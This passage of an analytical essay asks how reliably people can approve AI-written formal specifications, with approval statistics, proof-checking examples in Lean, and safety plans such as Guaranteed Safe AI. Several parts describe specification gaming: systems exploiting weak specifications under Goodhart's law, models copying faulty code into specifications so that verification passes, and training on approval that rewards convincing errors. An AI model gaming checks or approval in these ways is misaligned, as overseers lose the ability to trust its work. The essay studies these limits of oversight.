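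Such reviews cost more than generating specifications. The models' work cost an average of $0.65 per exercise. If an expert needed 15 minutes for each review, 300 reviews would take 75 hours, and all 3,037 would take about 19 working weeks. Wang and colleagues did not have humans review the other 2,737 exercises. If these contain errors at the same rate as the 300 reviewed, about 200 are wrong.

In a second review, two of the researchers examined 100 specifications written by models that the team had trained with this material. All 100 had passed the automatic checks. The reviewers did not know which model had written a specification or what its check results were. Each reviewed 60 specifications, so 20 were reviewed by both.

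They judged 90 of the 100 correct and agreed on all 20 that they both saw, including two with errors. Their agreement is encouraging, but without an independent list of errors, we can't tell how many they both missed. Each of the ten errors they found came with an input that the specification wrongly allowed.

All ten were in preconditions. For example, three exercises stated that the answer would fit into 32 bits, a common size limit for whole numbers, but the specifications left this out. A program that was correct for the exercise could then fail on an input it was never meant to handle. Before the review, software had compared these preconditions with the reference versions on random inputs, but random inputs rarely reach the limit that a missing condition would have set. The reviewers could find the omission by comparing the precondition with the exercise's list of constraints.

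## What the results imply for human approval of AI-written specifications

AUXSPEC's reviewer was an expert who worked slowly through a fixed list of questions. Few specifications will get such a careful review, but several plans for making AI-written software reliable, or AI systems safe, would have people approve specifications that AI systems propose. In the experiments, a person's approval was only weak evidence that a statement was correct. How much this matters depends on how often AI systems propose correct specifications and on what other checks are used.

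### Two plans that need people to approve specifications

In "vibe coding", a term the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy introduced in 2025, people describe a program in English and accept an AI system's code with little or no review. Lahiri thinks they should check a specification instead. Under his plan, which he calls intent formalization, AI systems translate what a user wants into statements that software can check.

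Lahiri's example is a request to remove duplicates from a list. For [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], this could mean keeping one copy of each number, which gives [1, 2, 3, 4]. It could also mean dropping every number that occurs more than once, which gives [1, 3, 4]. A language model will typically assume the first meaning without asking. A postcondition makes the choice visible:

```
all(numbers.count(x) == 1 for x in result)
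all(x in result for x in numbers if numbers.count(x) == 1)
```

The first line requires every number in the result to occur exactly once in the input. The second requires the result to include every such number. A user who wanted one copy of each number should reject this postcondition.

The specifications in Lahiri's plan range from a few tests to complete descriptions in a specialized language, from which software generates the code. A system called 3DGen has produced verified code this way for reading 20 standard network formats. Lahiri expects specifications to become the "primary interface" between what people intend and what machines do, and he considers checking them the central bottleneck.

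*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets a more ambitious goal of giving AI systems a quantitative guarantee of safety, which requires three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier proves that the system meets the specification in that model, or calculates an upper limit on the probability that it will not.

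They rank the possible sources of a safety specification by how much safety each would provide if it worked:

| Level | Source of the safety specification |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 1 | Human judges who rely on intuition |
| 2 | English text that an AI system interprets |
| 3 | Formal rules that people write for a few manageable properties |
| 4 | Formal rules in which neural networks supply the meaning of some concepts |
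| 5 | Formal rules that AI systems write and people audit, part by part |
| 6 | Formal rules that people write for comprehensive properties |
| 7 | A complete formal account of everything people might want |

The experiments are most relevant to Level 5, whose place above Level 3 depends on the auditors finding the errors. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that people would not have to understand the proofs, because a program of a few hundred lines can check them, but no such program can check whether the specification is what people want.

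A later essay, *Asking the Right Question* (2026), expresses doubt that AI systems could take over this part of the work. It suggests that knowing what a person wants may be inseparable from being a person, and that wanting "isn't obviously a thing you can outsource". An addendum on an OpenAI model's disproof of a geometry conjecture in May 2026 argues that informal expert review alone will not keep up with such work, which makes formal checks more important.

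Both plans therefore still rely on people to judge whether specifications are correct, which participants in the experiments found difficult. Kaufman and colleagues mention Lahiri's plan and call the assumption that developers can evaluate such specifications "largely unexamined".

### Why a proof cannot repair a wrong specification

A proof that a program meets its specification shows that whenever an input satisfies the precondition, the result satisfies the postcondition. It does not show that the specification matches what the user intended. Suppose a user wants [1, 3, 4] in Lahiri's example but approves a postcondition that requires one copy of each number. An AI system can then write code that returns [1, 2, 3, 4], and a verifier can prove that the code meets the specification for every possible list, even though the program does not do what the user wanted.

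Attempting a proof can expose some specifications that are too strong. The proof fails if no program can meet the specification, or if the specification conflicts with existing code that is correct, and somebody may then investigate. A specification that is too weak doesn't cause this kind of failure, because it only makes the proof easier.

Mathematicians face the same problem with proofs in Lean. Hales (2026) recalls in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 work-years. In 2026, Anthropic's AI generated 13 million lines of Lean for a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Lean can check every step of such a proof, but someone still has to confirm that the theorem in Lean is the intended one. A university lecture, *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean*,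 identifies translation into Lean as the step where a successful check can "still certify the wrong theorem".

According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a November post on a blog for mathematicians, the first thing to check about an AI-generated proof is whether its formal statement matches the intended theorem. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is at least 3. The post gives a two-line Lean version that looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts the statement as well-formed, though it would reject any attempted proof. Any mathematician who knows Lean could spot the mistake by reading the two lines.

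A mistake in the other direction can go unnoticed even after a successful proof. In 2022, a reader of an OpenAI blog post found a typo in the formal version of an algebra problem: a condition meant for one function had been applied to another. Polu (2022) replied that the typo had made the statement "much easier than the original one", but that the proof was still valid for the statement as shown. Student contractors had written the formal statements, so people can introduce such errors as well as miss them.

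Some statements are too long for a quick reading. The company Axiom used AI to prove the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. According to Xena, understanding the Lean statement requires reading about 5,600 lines of definitions from an AI-generated library. The post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases in the list.

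The post presents the proof as the strongest evidence that this statement is right. That is reasonable for some errors. If a faulty definition had left a group out of the list, the theorem would have been false and Lean would have rejected any proof. But if the list had included something extra by mistake, the theorem would only have been easier to prove.

Readers can also assume that a formal proof covers more than it does. When OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers in October 2026, 290 of the results came with Lean code. In about 38 of these, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did, but a reader who knew only that a paper came with Lean code might have assumed so. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support a large, coordinated effort to put mathematics into formal languages, but warn that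 doing this badly would probably cause lasting damage.

### What one approval is worth

Participants in the 2026 experiment accepted 73.9% of the correct postconditions and 51.0% of the incorrect ones. They were therefore 1.45 times as likely to accept a correct postcondition as an incorrect one (0.739 divided by 0.510), so one approval multiplies the odds that a postcondition is correct by 1.45. In the 2012 experiments, this factor ranged from 1.27 to 2.9 across the six groups. The true 2012 factors may be slightly higher, because blank answers seem to have been counted as mistakes.

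Suppose that an AI system proposes 100 specifications, of which 90 are correct, and that people judge them as accurately as the participants judged postconditions in 2026:

| | Correct | Incorrect | Share incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed | 90 | 10 | 10% |
| Approved | 67 | 5 | 7% |
| Rejected | 23 | 5 | 17% |

Human approval reduces the share of incorrect specifications only from 10% to 7%. Most of the rejected specifications are also correct, so rejecting one mostly creates extra work.

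The more clauses a specification has, the more likely it is to contain an error. If each clause has a 10% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, a specification with ten clauses has a 65% chance of containing at least one error. For ten clauses that reviewers have approved, the chance is 52%. Reviewers would also have rejected about a quarter of the correct clauses, which weakens the specification unless somebody restores them.

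A critical system might need specifications of which only one in a thousand is wrong. Raising the odds of correctness from 9:1 to 999:1 means multiplying them by 111. If each approval multiplies the odds by 1.45, 13 independent reviewers would all have to approve. Only 2% of correct proposals would get all 13 approvals.

A majority vote would avoid most of this waste but hardly improve the result. If at least seven of the 13 reviewers had to approve, 97% of correct proposals would pass, but so would 53% of incorrect ones. The odds that a proposal is correct would rise only from 9:1 to about 16:1. When reviewers each accept slightly more than half of the incorrect proposals, adding voters makes a majority more likely to accept an incorrect one.

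These calculations also assume that reviewers make unrelated mistakes, which is too optimistic. With an acceptance rate of 51%, the chance that 13 reviewers would all approve the same incorrect proposal is about 1 in 6,300. But 90% of participants accepted the incorrect postcondition for `common`. If other reviewers accepted it at the same rate, all 13 would approve it about a quarter of the time. The 90% comes from only about ten people, but it shows why a large panel may not catch an error that most people miss.

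The factor of 1.45 could be higher under better conditions. The ten programmers who explained their thinking aloud recognized 75% of the correct postconditions and accepted only 20% of the incorrect ones, a factor of 3.75. One such approval would reduce the share of incorrect proposals from 10% to 3%. Requiring four such approvals would be enough to reach 999 correct proposals for every incorrect one, and nearly a third of correct proposals would get all four. Ten people is a small sample, but the result suggests that how people review may matter more than how many people review.

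### How often models get specifications right

The value of approval also depends on the share of proposals that are correct before review. With a factor of 1.45, the correct share rises from 90% of all proposals to 93% of approved ones, from 50% to 59%, or from 25% to 33%. Recent studies suggest very different starting shares, partly because they measure different things.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, gave language models descriptions of programming-contest problems and C programs that people had written to solve them. In 903 cases the program was wrong, but the researchers did not tell the models. A faithful specification would follow the description and expose the bug. GPT-5.5 produced one for 26.0% of these programs, GPT-5.4-mini for 24.6% and DeepSeek-v4-pro for 24.3%.

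To classify the specifications, the researchers tried to verify each program against its specification. They also ran the program on up to 40 tests with the specification inserted as a check. The results for GPT-5.5 were:

| Specification | Programs |
|---|---|
| Matched the description and exposed the bug | 235 |
| Failed verification but did not match the description | 156 |
| Passed verification because it described the faulty code | 27 |
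| Passed verification because it was too weak | 6 |
| Impossible to classify reliably | 303 |
| Contained syntax or type errors | 176 |

The overall figure probably understates what GPT-5.5 could do. Of the 424 specifications the researchers could classify, 55% were correct. In a sample of 50, people judged 15 correct, while the automatic method found only seven. The researchers also turned off the models' thinking mode, in which a model reasons at length before it answers.

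In 27 cases, GPT-5.5 wrote a specification that matched the bug, even though it had both the description and the code. Bertrand Meyer had warned of this danger when specifications are derived from the code alone. A reviewer might notice the conflict with the description, but someone who compared the specification only with the code would find that they agreed.

A model can even raise its verification rate by copying the code. When Wang, Chen and colleagues tested correct programs, 22.7% of the specifications passed if the models saw only the code, and 18.5% if they also saw the description. In one problem, the task was to count the cells in a diamond-shaped figure that grows in steps. Given only the code, GPT-5.5 copied the program's formula into the postcondition, which the verifier proved immediately. Given the description too, it defined the figure step by step, as the problem did, but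 the verifier could not complete the proof.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, tried to separate the quality of a specification from the difficulty of proving it. Models wrote specifications for the 164 HumanEval functions in Rocq, a proof-checking language similar to Lean. For each function, the researchers used an average of 756 correct outputs and ten incorrect ones. A specification passed if a language model could prove that the specification accepted all the correct outputs and could not prove that it accepted any of the incorrect ones.

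The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, succeeded on 28% of the functions, and GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Opus each succeeded on about 15%. But when Gemini was given specifications by human experts, it could prove that they accepted all the correct outputs for only 30% of the specifications. The low scores therefore reflect the limits of the prover as well as the quality of the specifications. Many attempts also failed because of invalid syntax, and software would reject these before a reviewer saw them. The newest of the six models in the study date from 2025.

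As far as the researchers could determine, the specifications that accepted every correct output also rejected the ten incorrect ones. This is encouraging evidence that models rarely write overly weak specifications for short functions, although testing ten incorrect outputs cannot reveal every gap.

*An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (Fan, Tran and colleagues, 2026) reports the most favourable figure. Models completed the specifications of 303 C functions for VeriFast, a static checker for programs that handle memory directly, and kept to the intended behaviour in 92% of preconditions and postconditions. However, only 31.4% of the functions passed verification, and most of the errors examined came from unfamiliarity with VeriFast. The task was easier than writing a specification from scratch, because some prompts already contained formal preconditions and postconditions,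 which the model only had to preserve.

Assuming that 90% of proposals are correct is therefore reasonable for short, clearly described functions, especially after software has removed invalid proposals. Reviewers also judged 90 of 100 specifications correct in AUXSPEC's second review, and all of these had passed automatic checks. For code that may contain bugs, 90% looks too high, at least for the models and settings that Wang, Chen and colleagues tested.

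### How real approval differs from the experiments

Every incorrect postcondition behind the factor of 1.45 was too strong, so the factor does not measure whether people notice what a specification leaves out. Such omissions matter greatly for safety, because a missing rule cannot prevent unsafe behavior. The capture-the-flag experiment tested this kind of error, and participants got those cases wrong more often than right, but its published results do not include the approval rates needed for a similar calculation.

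Lahiri's postcondition for removing duplicates shows how easy a gap is to miss. For [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], it rejects [1, 2, 3, 4] as intended, but it accepts [4, 3, 1, 1] because it doesn't prevent the result from repeating or reordering numbers. Lahiri uses it only to distinguish two meanings of a request, which it does well. A user who approved it as a complete specification would allow a program that adds duplicates to the list.

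Such gaps matter more when an AI system searches for a program or plan that meets the specification. A human programmer who knows the purpose of the function is unlikely to return [4, 3, 1, 1]. A system that gets credit for any result the specification allows has less reason to avoid it. Dalrymple and colleagues connect this problem to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. A formal measure of "harm" may agree with human judgement in ordinary situations but fail once a powerful system optimizes against it. They conclude that a safety specification may have to be highly accurate. They also require that a system be able to satisfy the specification completely, so that it gains nothing by optimizing further.

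Users who approve specifications for their own programs have an important advantage over the participants because they know what they want, while the participants had to work from somebody else's code or description. A user can say immediately whether removing duplicates from [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] should leave a 2. This probably helps most with misunderstandings of the request and less with errors such as the misplaced count in the postcondition for `common`, where a reader may know exactly what the function should do and still misread the logic.

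Users also lack the answer key that the researchers had. They may not have decided what should happen in unusual cases, and may accept a proposal that settles the question for them. The TiCoder experiment suggested that people can approve a result they would not have worked out themselves.

Dalrymple and colleagues want the acceptable level of risk to come from collective deliberation. An auditor of a safety specification for a widely used AI system would then have to judge whether the formal rules match a decision that many people made together, probably in ordinary language, rather than the auditor's own wishes. For rules against harmful advice, the auditor would also need to know what the advice could lead to, and people disagree about what counts as harm. The students and programmers in the experiments had a much simpler standard to apply.

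### What supporters of these plans can reply

Supporters can argue that specifications give people less to read than code does. Lahiri notes that one well-chosen class invariant can replace hundreds of specifications for individual functions. The earlier calculation supports him, because a specification with one approved clause has a 7% chance of containing an error, compared with 52% for a specification with ten. This comparison assumes that the single clause is no harder to judge than each of the ten, which nobody seems to have tested.

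Specifications can be long, however. The programs that Fan and colleagues used averaged 43 lines of code and 81 lines of specifications. Many of those lines only help the verifier find a proof, and a person can ignore them because the verifier checks them. In one example, adding an item to the end of a list required 34 lines of such help, but the precondition and postcondition were only one line each. The reader still has to understand the definitions those two lines use. Theorem statements in Lean also vary in length. Fermat's Last Theorem can be stated in two lines, but the classification of finite simple groups needs thousands.

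Specialists could also take much more time than the participants did. AUXSPEC's reviewer found errors that all the automatic checks had missed, but Yang and colleagues caution that even experts may overlook subtle errors. Expert review is also slow. Writing and reviewing Yang and colleagues' 164 specifications took experts several weeks of work, though most of the functions are only a few lines long. If AI systems generate specifications as quickly as they now generate proofs, experts will have to choose which ones to read.

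Another reply is to begin with properties that are easy to state. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest machines that nobody can log into without the right credentials, and DNA synthesizers that cannot make certain pathogens. They also point out that a whole system can be easier to specify than its parts. For instance, engineers can define avoiding a collision even if they can't define recognizing a pedestrian correctly. Human approval is more plausible for rules like these, since an auditor can check a short rule against its clear purpose. Approving them would not guarantee that an AI system will never cause serious harm.

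The most promising response is to combine human approval with other checks. A single check that accepted 99% of correct specifications would have to reject about 99.1% of incorrect ones to raise the odds that a specification is correct from 9:1 to 999:1. If two independent checks each accepted 99% of correct specifications, each would have to reject only about 91% of incorrect ones. Tests, altered outputs and questions about single cases could all serve as additional checks, and each would reduce reliance on a person's reading of the formula.

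The October study by Wang, Chen and colleagues suggests how much a layer might contribute. When GPT-5.5 wrote specifications from the description and the code, 25.2% of the correct programs passed verification against them, compared with 3.7% of the faulty ones. Passing multiplied the odds that a program was correct by almost seven. The factor was about two with DeepSeek-v4-pro and 1.6 with GPT-5.4-mini. These figures concern the correctness of the program, not the specification. Failing verification is also weak evidence that a program is faulty, because three quarters of the correct programs failed against GPT-5.5's specifications too.

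The layers must also fail in different ways, which is unlikely if one model writes the specification, the code and the tests. Feedback from one layer can even introduce errors into another. When GPT-5.5 repaired its specifications for faulty programs using the verifier's messages and a model acting as judge, the share of correct specifications peaked after the first round and then fell. The researchers suggest that continued repair can move a specification closer to the faulty code.

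Finally, better models will make fewer errors. If 99% of proposals were correct, an approval with a factor of 1.45 would reduce the share of incorrect ones from 1% to 0.7%. Most of the gain in accuracy would come from the model, and reviewers would reject about 53 correct proposals for every incorrect one they caught. Developers would have good reason to ignore the reviews, even though the few remaining errors might be serious.

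Training a model on human approval can also favour errors that people miss, because a convincing mistake gets the same reward as a correct answer. Dalrymple and colleagues expect AI systems to help with the checking too, by criticizing proposed specifications and finding cases where two candidates differ. The user could then reject a concrete case such as [4, 3, 1, 1], but would depend on the critic to find the cases that matter, including those missed by the system that wrote the specification.
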